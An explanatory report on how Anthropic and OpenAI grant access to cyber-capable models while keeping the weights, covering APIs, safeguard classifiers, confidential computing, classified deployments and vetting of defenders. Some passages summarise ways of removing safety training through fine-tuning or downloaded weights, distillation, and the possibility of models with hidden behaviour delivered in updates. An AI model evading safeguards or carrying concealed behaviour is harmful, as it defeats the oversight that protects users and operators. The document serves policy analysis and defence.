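# Giving new organisations access to frontier AI models without handing over the weights

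## Using a model without possessing it

A company that has trained a powerful AI model can give other organisations a copy to run on their own machines, or it can keep every copy and answer requests they send over the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, do the latter with their strongest models. This lets them choose their users, monitor what those users do and cut them off, which matters when the same model could help someone break into a bank. How far this control extends depends on what a model physically is and where it runs.

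### Weights, inference and the hosted API

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Meta's 2022 model OPT-175B has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it like any other. Running the model, however, requires several specialised processors with enough combined fast memory to hold all the weights at once.

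Inference means running a model. The software splits the input text into tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. It converts the tokens into numbers, applies many layers of arithmetic using the weights, and produces a probability for every possible next token. It computes P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ; θ), where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens so far and θ stands for the weights. The software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation with the same weights until the answer is complete. The answer depends on the weights but does not contain them, so a company can sell answers without handing over the model.

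With a hosted API, the model runs on someone else's computers. The customer's program sends instructions, any text or files to work on, a few settings, and a credential that identifies the account. It gets back the generated text, a code showing why the text stopped, and a token count for billing. For Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that set off the events of April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, once an initial allowance of credits has run out. At those prices, a security team that sent two million tokens of source code and received 200,000 tokens of findings would pay $75. The team would not receive the weights or see the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer, or the inner workings of any checks the provider runs alongside the model.

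In security work, the model's output is often a command, such as one to scan a server. The customer's software runs the command and sends the result back as the next input, and this loop may continue for hours. The provider therefore handles the text of the whole exchange, but the scan or attack itself happens on machines the provider may not control.

### Structured access and graded release

Developers used to argue about release mainly in terms of whether to publish the code and weights. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) instead described a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use remotely, so a developer can offer the tool while withholding the information. Shevlane calls this structured access. The developer has to restrict what users do with the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it.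 Both are much easier when the software runs on the developer's servers than on the user's hardware.

A year later, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face set out six levels of release, from least to most open, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023): fully closed; gradual or staged release; hosted access through a simple web or chat interface; cloud or API access; downloadable access; and fully open release, which also includes the training data and other components. Her example of staged release is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while it studied possible harms. Solaiman treats gating, the choice of who gets access, as a separate decision. A developer can gate an API or leave it open to anyone who pays, and it can try to gate a download as well.

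Both authors address the objection that such an arrangement centralises power in whoever runs the servers. Solaiman adds that hosted access limits what outside researchers can learn about a model. OpenAI has voiced a similar worry. In May 2026, CyberScoop's coverage of the company's cyber programme quoted an earlier post in which OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI still vets applicants. One proposed remedy, from Toh and Jain (2026) in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, is for regulators rather than developers to administer the rules on who may use what.

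### API, fine-tuning and download compared

A provider that hosts a model behind an API can monitor prompts and answers, because they pass through its machines. It can also cap the number of requests, tighten its safeguards overnight, or cancel a customer's credential. But Solaiman points out that a releasing organisation cannot fully monitor whether users share credentials or screens with people it never approved. Cancelling a credential does not take back what the customer has already obtained, such as a working attack program. The API also exposes some information about the model. Researchers used a testing tool from EleutherAI to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API alone, and a determined customer can train another model on the answers, a practice known as distillation.

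Fine-tuning also lets the customer change the weights to suit a particular job, by training the model further on a smaller set of examples. The customer uploads the examples, the provider's computers do the training, and the customer then sends requests to the altered version without ever holding it. The provider can inspect the examples and the later prompts, reject a training set, and delete the altered version. But earlier training put some of the model's restrictions into the weights, which the customer can now influence. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues removed the protections of a closed model through its fine-tuning API, and another in which Qi and colleagues found that even harmless examples can erode a model's safety training. Toh and Jain nonetheless call such an attack "detectable and revocable" by the provider. It is plainly revocable, but whether it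 is detectable is less clear. They give no detection rate, and Qi and colleagues' result suggests that a provider could inspect a training set, find nothing wrong with it, and still end up with a less safe model.

Toh and Jain list what a host can do after release: monitor usage, limit its rate, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy. The new holder can also retrain it. Lermen and colleagues, whose work Toh and Jain cite, undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. A licence may still forbid misuse, but enforcing it requires finding the offender and taking them to court.

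Solaiman thinks that letting only selected people download a model creates some barrier, but calls it unreliable as a technical mechanism because people share files within their own circles. A plan to delay releasing the weights can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted interface before it released the weights, and the weights leaked twelve days later.

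Whether a model is hosted or downloadable does not by itself determine how safe it is. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, separates availability from accessibility: a published model may be useless to someone without the hardware or skill to run it, while a closed model with an easy interface can reach a great many people, some of them malicious. Hosting gives the provider the means to control how a model is used, but how much control it exercises depends on whom it lets in and what it checks.

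### Dual-use work and safeguard classifiers

Checking is difficult in cybersecurity because much of the work is dual-use, serving defenders and attackers alike. Suppose a hospital's security team learns of a possible flaw in the program that runs its patient portal. Many reported flaws are harmless in practice, and a patch may take the portal offline, so the team wants to know whether this one can be exploited. It writes a test exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to get in. If it works, the team patches the portal and runs the exploit again to confirm that the patch holds. A criminal could use the same exploit against another hospital that has not yet patched the flaw.

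Nothing in the code distinguishes the two cases. In its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model with abilities close to those of Mythos that it opened to the public in June 2026, Anthropic says the difference is context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" An ordinary API request gives little evidence of either, so Anthropic sets its limits by type of task. Under the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), any user may have Anthropic's generally available models review code for security, patch known issues or look for vulnerabilities in the user's own source code. Anthropic's safety checks may interrupt some other tasks, including exploit validation, which is the hospital team's job.

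Those checks are safeguard classifiers, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes as smaller automated AI systems that detect when somebody asks the main model for a restricted task or when the main model produces a harmful output. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1*, they run on every request to Fable 5 and cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document the user did not write can trigger a block. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes by default to a less capable model, with a notice to the user. An API customer who has not set up such a fallback gets a response with a stop reason instead of an answer.

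A classifier can flag harmless requests (false positives) or miss dangerous ones (false negatives), and a developer who broadens it to catch more dangerous requests will also flag more harmless ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate biologists, and began to narrow the block on August 6, 2026. In Anthropic's own testing, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. That figure measures the drop in interruptions to users and doesn't show what share of dangerous requests get through.

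Classifiers also depend on hosting. SC Media reports that Fable's safeguards first check the model's activations for signs of misuse, then use a classifier at a second stage. Only the party running the model can read its activations, and anyone with a downloaded copy could run it without the classifier.

A model's own refusals come from training and sit in the weights, so turning off external screening does not remove them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results on an internal set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them when OpenAI's external screening was on, and with 2.0% when it was off for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained further for security work, complied with 95.0%. OpenAI chose the requests and scored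 the responses. Because the requests were at the difficult end of the field, the small gap between the first two figures is weak evidence about everyday defence, where OpenAI concedes that its screening does block legitimate work. For the most sensitive tasks, however, turning off the screening made almost no difference, and OpenAI had to offer a model with different weights, which it could also do without handing them over.

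### April 2026

All this became urgent on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into working pieces of an attack and join those into a complete one. Anthropic had a commercial interest in an impressive announcement, but the British government's AI Security Institute ran its own trials. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes a step up over earlier models, with significant improvement on simulated multi-step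 attacks. Defenders wanted the same abilities that made general release look reckless, so that they could find their own flaws before somebody else did. By June 9, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies and maintainers of critical software access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic said that the project's members would move into an expanded Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI announced its counterpart, Daybreak, in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the program offers verified defenders more capable and permissive tools under stronger verification and oversight.

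## Where the model runs and who controls it

Suppose the hospital team from the earlier example wants to know whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in its patient portal, and OpenAI has approved the hospital for GPT-6 Cyber, one of its specialised security models. The team's request passes through several systems before an answer comes back, and different people can read, change or stop the request along the way.

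### One request, step by step

The request starts on the hospital's own computer, where a program combines the instructions, the relevant source code and the results of any earlier steps. The hospital controls everything at this stage, so it can remove passwords and patient records or send nothing. Anyone who has broken into that computer can also read and rewrite the request. The program then encrypts the request before sending it over the internet. A telecoms company that carries it can see where it is going and can block it, but cannot read it or change it without being detected.

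OpenAI's servers decrypt the request and check where it came from. According to OpenAI, a request for GPT-6 Cyber needs a key from a project in which the hospital has turned on Daybreak Red, the access level for offensive testing. The request must also come from an approved internet address. A stolen key should therefore fail from a thief's home but could work from inside the hospital's network. OpenAI can reject the request here, and the hospital's administrator can end the project's access to the model by turning Daybreak off.

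The request names the model and the access level separately, so choosing the Daybreak Red access level does not switch the hospital to GPT-6 Cyber or approve it for that model. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, a general-purpose model, a request that omits the access level gets the standard safeguards, even if the customer is approved for looser ones. This stops a developer from using relaxed safeguards by accident, but an intruder with a working key can still specify the access level.

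Safeguard classifiers may then screen the request and block it or send it to a weaker model. A request that passes reaches the processors that hold the weights. The text must be in readable form for the model to process it, so whoever administers those processors could read the prompt, add instructions to it, swap in a different version of the model or cut the answer short. The provider's rules may forbid most of this, but the hospital can't check from outside whether anyone follows them.

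More classifiers may check the answer as the model generates it, and the provider can withhold it. Once the hospital receives the answer, the hospital controls what happens to it and to any command in it.

Encryption protects a request in transit from outsiders, but not from whoever runs the model. If the model moves to someone else's machines, the power to read and refuse requests moves with it.

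### Cloud resale and in-country processing

Many organisations already rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft and would rather buy AI models there too. As of October 6, 2026, Anthropic lets customers reach the models in its Cyber Verification Program through its own API or any of the three cloud companies. A cloud customer first proves to Anthropic that it controls its cloud account, usually by having an administrator run a command there. Access to the Mythos models starts about five business days after Anthropic approves the customer.

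What Anthropic can check depends on the product, even within one cloud company. Anthropic offers two products through Amazon. On Claude Platform on AWS, customers can apply for any access tier once they have linked their accounts. On Amazon Bedrock, only organisations exempt from Anthropic's data retention rule can use the program for now, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic before they can use the program. Anthropic also plans a service called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that would let eligible organisations keep the stored data in cloud infrastructure they control.

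OpenAI also sells some of its security models through Bedrock. On OpenAI's own API, the hospital can set its access level in each request. On Bedrock, Daybreak Blue (the level for defensive work) and Daybreak Red have separate model names, so the customer picks a level by picking a model.

A cloud company that runs the inference itself needs a copy of the weights in its machines' memory. It becomes another party that could read prompts, switch off the service or have the weights stolen. Its contract with the developer may forbid it to read prompts or copy the weights, and it would put a large business at risk by breaking that contract. But the developer still has to rely on the cloud company's staff and security as well as its own.

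A bank whose regulator wants its records to stay in the country can ask for inference in a local data centre, where the provider or cloud company then keeps a copy of the weights. People elsewhere may still be able to see the data, since an administrator abroad may be able to log in remotely and the provider may want copies of flagged requests. On Google's Agent Platform, Anthropic handles data sharing separately from processing location, and a customer turns sharing on for each model and each location it uses. A bank that chose a local data centre for privacy would still have to ask where the shared data goes. Local processing also gives the local government some leverage, because it can give orders to whoever operates a data centre on its territory.

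### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses features of the processor to stop the owner of a machine from looking at what runs on it. The processor encrypts or isolates the part of memory that holds the model and the prompt. An administrator who controls the rest of the machine can shut it down but cannot read that memory.

It is harder to prove to a remote party that the protection is on. Engineers do this through an exchange called attestation. When the machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The remote party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it has approved. If the fingerprints match, the remote party sends the key that decrypts the weights, or a prompt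 that only that software can decrypt.

A developer could use attestation to run its model in a customer's data centre without giving the customer a readable copy of the weights. A customer could use attestation to hide prompts from the cloud company that owns the machine, and also from the developer, but only if the approved software sends nothing out. Attestation proves only which software is running, so the software's fingerprint will still match if the approved version forwards every prompt to the developer.

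The developer can also shut off access by withholding the key the next time the machine starts. A copy already running will continue until the machine restarts, unless its software must periodically renew its authorisation.

Confidential computing depends on the chip's protections. Researchers have broken several of these, some by tampering with the hardware and others by measuring how long operations take. A customer with the machine in its own building has plenty of time to try such attacks. Confidential computing therefore makes it harder to steal weights from a customer's site, but the developer still has to decide whether it trusts the customer.

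### Isolated and classified networks

Some customers will not send requests outside their own networks. A military network may have no internet connection, so the provider has to deliver the model and let the customer run it. Dario Amodei claims that Anthropic, which he runs, was the first frontier AI company to put models on the US government's classified networks (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026).

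In 2026 the courts had to consider whether Anthropic could still reach those models. The company had refused to let the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In a March filing quoted in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government warned that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations. Anthropic denied that it could, telling a federal appeals court in an April filing that it had no visibility into the deployed technology and no "kill switch" for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

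The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on August 27, gives the most detailed account. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic only provides the model to the department or to a main defence contractor. Once they have deployed it, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the department's prompts. The government version, Claude Gov, has a monitoring tool that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot intervene.

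The technical evidence came from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He was not a neutral witness, but the government had good reason to contradict him if it could, and it didn't. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in a March 17 declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off the department's use of Claude. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risks of model updates. By the summer the government was arguing that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". This is strong evidence about Claude on the department's systems, but another provider could build an expiry date into the software it delivers with a model.

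According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Before the department approves a new model, it and the cloud companies test how the model responds to realistic prompts. Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise these tests. The government argued that Anthropic might still deliver a "poisoned" model. Judge Lin saw no reason to suspect that it would, but she accepted that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update without detection. The department can refuse a new model or keep the old one, but it cannot be sure from testing that a new model has no hidden behaviour.

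Anthropic won that case, then lost a parallel one under a different law. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the law's sense, by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the law did not require a bad motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department therefore had reason to fear that a defence system relying on Claude might fail to engage.

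The two rulings seem to clash. Lin had described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Timing explains part of the difference. Anthropic cannot block a request on an isolated network, but before delivery it can train a model to refuse some requests wherever it runs. Being able to switch such a model off doesn't let the department make it comply. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had aimed the law at sabotage, not at restrictions that an American company openly builds into its product. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that the case was still open in November 2026.

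The table lists the hosting arrangements. The row on isolated networks covers Claude on the department's systems, and the last row covers published weights for comparison.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can update or disable the model | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | The provider | The provider, at any time | Prompts and answers as it processes them |
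| Cloud resale | The cloud company, if it runs the inference | The cloud company can stop the service; the provider supplies new versions and can withdraw a customer's approval | Depends on the product and on the data sharing the customer turns on |
| In-country processing | The provider or cloud company, at a local site | The same company, subject to local law | The same as with that company elsewhere, unless the contract limits it |
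| Isolated government network | The government or its contractor | The government or its contractor; the provider can only offer a replacement | Neither prompts nor risk scores |
| Confidential computing | The machine's owner has an encrypted copy; another party may hold the key | The key holder can refuse the next start; the owner can turn the machine off | Only what the approved software sends out |
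| Published weights | Anyone who downloads them | Each holder, for its own copy | Nothing |

### Why each extra copy adds risk

All copies of a model's weights are identical, so a thief needs only one. Suppose each site that holds the weights has a probability p of having them stolen in a given year, independently of the other sites. The chance of a theft from at least one of n sites is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that chance is 9.6% for ten sites and 39.5% for fifty. These numbers are only illustrative. Real sites often run the same software, so one flaw could expose many of them at once, and an extra site would then add less risk than the formula suggests. But each site also has its own administrators, repair technicians and backups, so a badly run one could add much more.

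In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, counted 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. They proposed five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. They recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Cloud resale and customer-hosted models work against both recommendations, because they put copies on more systems and give more people access. The researchers also recommended confidential computing, which, unlike ordinary disk encryption, protects the weights while a machine is using them.

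In May 2025, Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it was limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. A weight file is much larger than the model's ordinary answers, so the limit mainly slows a thief who has broken in and is trying to copy the weights. At one megabyte per second, a 350-gigabyte file takes about four days to copy, which gives defenders time to notice. Anthropic can set this limit on its own systems, but it depends on a partner to set it at the partner's site. On a customer's premises, someone may be able to bypass the limit by physically removing the disk.

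Outsiders have little evidence for judging how well a developer guards its weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On measures to reduce risk, which include protecting the weights from theft, the median score was 21%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. A low score doesn't mean that the weights are easy to steal, because the category also covers safeguards against misuse and the scores rate written promises, not what companies do. But the paper also found that companies tend to promise to develop protections without specifying them in advance, so customers and regulators can't check them.

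### Tiered Language Models

Hosting and weight security are both meant to prevent unauthorised people from getting a model's weights. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes publishing the weights with some of the model's abilities locked. Anyone could download this kind of model, called a Tiered Language Model, and use its ordinary abilities. Approved users would also receive a secret key that unlocks the rest.

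Earlier researchers tried training a model to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Because the password was just more text, a modest amount of further training could bring out the hidden ability without it. In a Tiered Language Model, the key rearranges the weights instead. The key lists pairs of components to swap between layers. Some are attention heads, which relate different parts of a text to one another, and others are single neurons. The swaps move about 5% of the weights without changing their values, and the rearranged model behaves differently.

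Swapping parts of an ordinary trained model would wreck it, so El Feghali and colleagues train both arrangements from the start. During the first stage, only the keyed arrangement can adjust the weights that the key moves. The public arrangement has to learn to rely on the other 95%. In the second stage, the researchers freeze that 95% and train the movable weights, θ_S, on private data through the keyed arrangement. They minimise

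L(θ_S) = L_priv(θ_S) + β · KL(p_before ‖ p_after)

L_priv measures the keyed model's errors on the private data. The KL term measures how far the public model's predictions have drifted since before this stage, and β sets the weight of that term. The keyed model thus learns the private material while the penalty limits changes to the public model's predictions.

The researchers tested models with 180 million and 650 million weights, tiny by current standards. The larger one learned Spanish with the key, while its public arrangement did not improve at Spanish or get worse at English. After training on instructions, the keyed model won more than 85% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test judged by another AI model, against about 15% for the public model. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies, recalling every fact with the key and none without it. The researchers also built a version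 with three keys, which unlocked German, Turkish and Spanish in turn.

Training the keyed arrangement on every twentieth step added only about 5% to the computing for the first stage, and the public model needed only roughly 6% more steps than an ordinary one to do equally well. The key for the larger model is about 13 kilobytes, and the researchers calculate that one for a model with 200 billion weights would be about 540 kilobytes.

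El Feghali and colleagues then attacked the lock in three ways. They trained the public model on half of the biographies to see whether the other half would surface, and none did, even after 100 passes through the data. They tried incomplete keys, which recovered almost nothing until they contained more than 90% of the correct swaps. They also searched the weights for unusual magnitudes, which partly worked. A simple detector could identify many of the movable components, but not how the key rearranges them. They offer no mathematical proof of security, and they concede that a stronger attacker could use these magnitudes to narrow the search.

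The biography test is also easier for the lock to pass than a test of hacking skill would be. Knowing one invented person's salary doesn't help anyone guess another's, so an attacker with half the biographies had no way to work out the rest, but skills carry over from one example to the next. In the same experiment, the public model learned the biographies the attacker did have about as fast as an ordinary model did. Someone who wanted a locked skill in exploit writing might therefore ignore the key and train the public model on published exploits. The researchers did not test dangerous abilities, which models this small can't show.

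Even if the lock held, the developer would lose the monitoring, classifiers and usage limits of a hosted model, as with any download. Attackers could work on the file for years without sending the developer any requests. The key would also be a weakness, because it is small enough to email and opens every copy of the file. Each key has to be part of the original training, so the developer couldn't easily give every customer a different one, and might not be able to tell who leaked a key. The developer also couldn't cancel a key, because it would still open the old file even if the developer trained a new model with a new key.

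## Which organisations are admitted, and in what order

Anthropic itself chose nearly all the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. During the next six months, banks, regulators and governments that it had left out lobbied for access. By the end of that period, it was taking applications from security teams generally, and even from individual researchers with a paid account.

### Project Glasswing from April to October 2026

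On April 7, 2026, Anthropic named 12 launch organisations for Project Glasswing, counting itself. The other 11 were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Most of them make software or equipment that many other organisations rely on. JPMorganChase was the only bank. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It invited open-source maintainers to apply through a separate programme.

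In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. They added industries that the first group had mostly lacked, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Many were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code other organisations use. Anthropic said each new member would have to meet its security requirements before getting the model, though news reports generally said that all 150 had already been given it. The figure therefore counts organisations that Anthropic had selected, some of which may have started weeks later or not at all.

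Later that month the US government suspended all access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Beatrice Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026) mentions reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access among the causes. By August 21 the model was available again, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that companies on its Claude Enterprise plan could use it to scan their own code.

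On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, which had previously loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Organisations now apply for one of three access tiers. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the lowest tier, Defense Access, is open to security teams at businesses, universities, nonprofits and government bodies, and to individuals with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test defences. Specialized Access is for the few that test systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand was slowing Red Team decisions. It sets no target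 for Specialized Access because it reviews every applicant in depth with the US government.

Anthropic is moving early members into Specialized Access, the least restricted tier, and they need no new approval for the models they already use. A power company that joined in June therefore gets Specialized Access. A similar company applying in October would probably get Defense Access, since Anthropic warns that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for a less restricted tier.

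### Confirmed and reported members

AFP's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026) reports that Anthropic would not name the organisations it added in June. Most of the names in circulation come from the press. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* gives the longest list. It attributes the countries to one unnamed person and the inclusion of NATO to several, but gives no source for the companies. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* adds two more companies from unnamed sources. The main source on the American banks is CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, a Reuters report from April 20.

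The case of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, shows why it matters whether an organisation has been offered access or already has it. On June 1 its spokesperson told Dubois and Murgia (2026), in *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*, that Anthropic had offered the model but that "the conditions are still being agreed". How much access Anthropic would gain to the EU's own systems was still undecided. A day later, the Financial Times' unnamed sources said ENISA had access, but the European Commission had confirmed only an invitation.

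| Organisation | Evidence of access |
|---|---|
| The 11 outside launch partners | Anthropic named them on April 7 |
| UK AI Security Institute | It published its own tests of the model |
| Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley | Their chief executives confirmed it to analysts, as CNA reported |
| Bank of America, Citigroup | Unnamed sources in the same CNA report |
| Okta, Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom, Euroclear, Intercontinental Exchange, Swift | Financial Times, with no source given |
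| NATO | Unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times |
| ENISA | ENISA confirmed an offer; only unnamed people reported actual access |
| Netskope, Rubrik | Unnamed people who spoke to CyberScoop |

### How Anthropic chooses

In June Anthropic said that a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not explain how it made the estimates.

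This rule favours vendors over their customers. The hospital from the earlier examples would fall far short of 100 million people, but the company that writes its patient-records software might reach that number. If that company finds a flaw and issues a patch, every hospital that installs the patch benefits. The rule does less for software that only one organisation uses, such as a booking system that the hospital's own staff wrote, because no upstream vendor will find its flaws.

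By October Anthropic was judging applicants on different grounds. An early October version of its Cyber Verification Program page listed the reasons an organisation might not get in:

- Its main business may fall outside defence.
- Anthropic may be unable to confirm who it is and what it does.
- The legal environment may create a risk that somebody diverts the capability, or that a government compels the organisation to share its access.
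- It may mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which raises the risk that the capability gets passed on or put to another use.

Requirements also rise with the tier. A later version of the page omits this list, so a rejected applicant now has less information.

The June rule concerns the harm an attacker could do to an organisation, while most of the October factors concern the harm that could come from the organisation or through it. The two can conflict. For example, a telecoms company serving 200 million people is an obvious candidate under the June rule, but it might be refused under the October factors if its country's security services can demand access to its systems. Anthropic hasn't published how it weighs the two.

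Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on anonymous sources, that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the US National Security Agency to apply Mythos to intelligence work. The October factor covers organisations that serve intelligence agencies, so it does not strictly rule out dealing with an agency directly. But if the report is right, Anthropic was willing to supply at least one intelligence agency while treating other agencies' suppliers as a risk.

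### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI, by contrast, said it wanted to decide who gets access by objective criteria, chiefly identity checks, so that it would not have to choose the recipients itself. Its remark, quoted earlier, about not centrally deciding who gets to defend themselves reflects this aim. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted users more capable security tools, and on April 14, a week after the Glasswing announcement, it published plans to expand the programme.

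With clear criteria, applicants can find out what they need to prove, small security firms don't need contacts at the company, and the process can handle far more people than a hand-picked list. By June the Financial Times was reporting that OpenAI had given GPT-5.5, a model with similar capabilities to Mythos, to a larger group of trusted partners than Anthropic's.

But an identity check shows who an applicant is, which is weak evidence of what they'll do, since a criminal can have a valid passport and a registered company. OpenAI therefore has to look at the applicant's work too, which means judging legitimacy much as Anthropic does. It also kept its most permissive models for a narrower group. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, lists an April 30 TechCrunch article headlined "After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too".

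Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic now takes applications and publishes what evidence it wants from applicants, and OpenAI separately approves customers for its specialised security models. Neither company relies on identity alone when granting access for the most dangerous work.

### The case for letting defenders in first

Policy researchers call this approach differential access. Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, set it out in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). They described three policies for AI tools with cyber capabilities: promote access to the least risky, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the riskiest by default. Even under the last policy, they wanted some defenders to have access, so that those defenders could prepare before attackers obtained something similar.

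The argument rests on timing. When a defender finds and patches a flaw, the flaw is no longer there for an attacker who gets the same tool later. Suppose an organisation gets access on day t and needs r days to find its flaws, fix them and install the fixes. It is ready in time if

t + r ≤ a

where a is the day attackers get a comparable model. On June 2 Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. If attackers got such a model at the early end of that range, on December 2, the launch partners would have had 239 days. An organisation selected on June 2 would have had at most 183, and one approved on October 6 only 57. At the late end, the October organisation would have 239 days, as many as the launch partners had in the first case.

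Nobody knows a, because attackers may have to wait longer if a rival company's model has good safeguards, or not wait at all if they steal an approved user's credentials. Anthropic also made its forecast while it was justifying its own programme. But r matters as much as a, and early users learned something about it. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Reuters, for *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), that his team spent a weekend working out how to use the model before looking for any bugs. Banks were patching some flaws in days that they might previously have left for weeks. An organisation that cannot work that fast gets less from early access.

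Organisations left out face the same attackers on day a, and how badly off they are depends on whose code they run. An excluded bank that uses Linux can install the fixes that Linux maintainers have made with Mythos, but it has to do so quickly, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the patch changed. The bank gets no fixes from anyone else for its own software. Banks have a lot of such software, much of it old, and one of Reuters' sources called Mythos particularly good at finding flaws in proprietary as well as open-source code.

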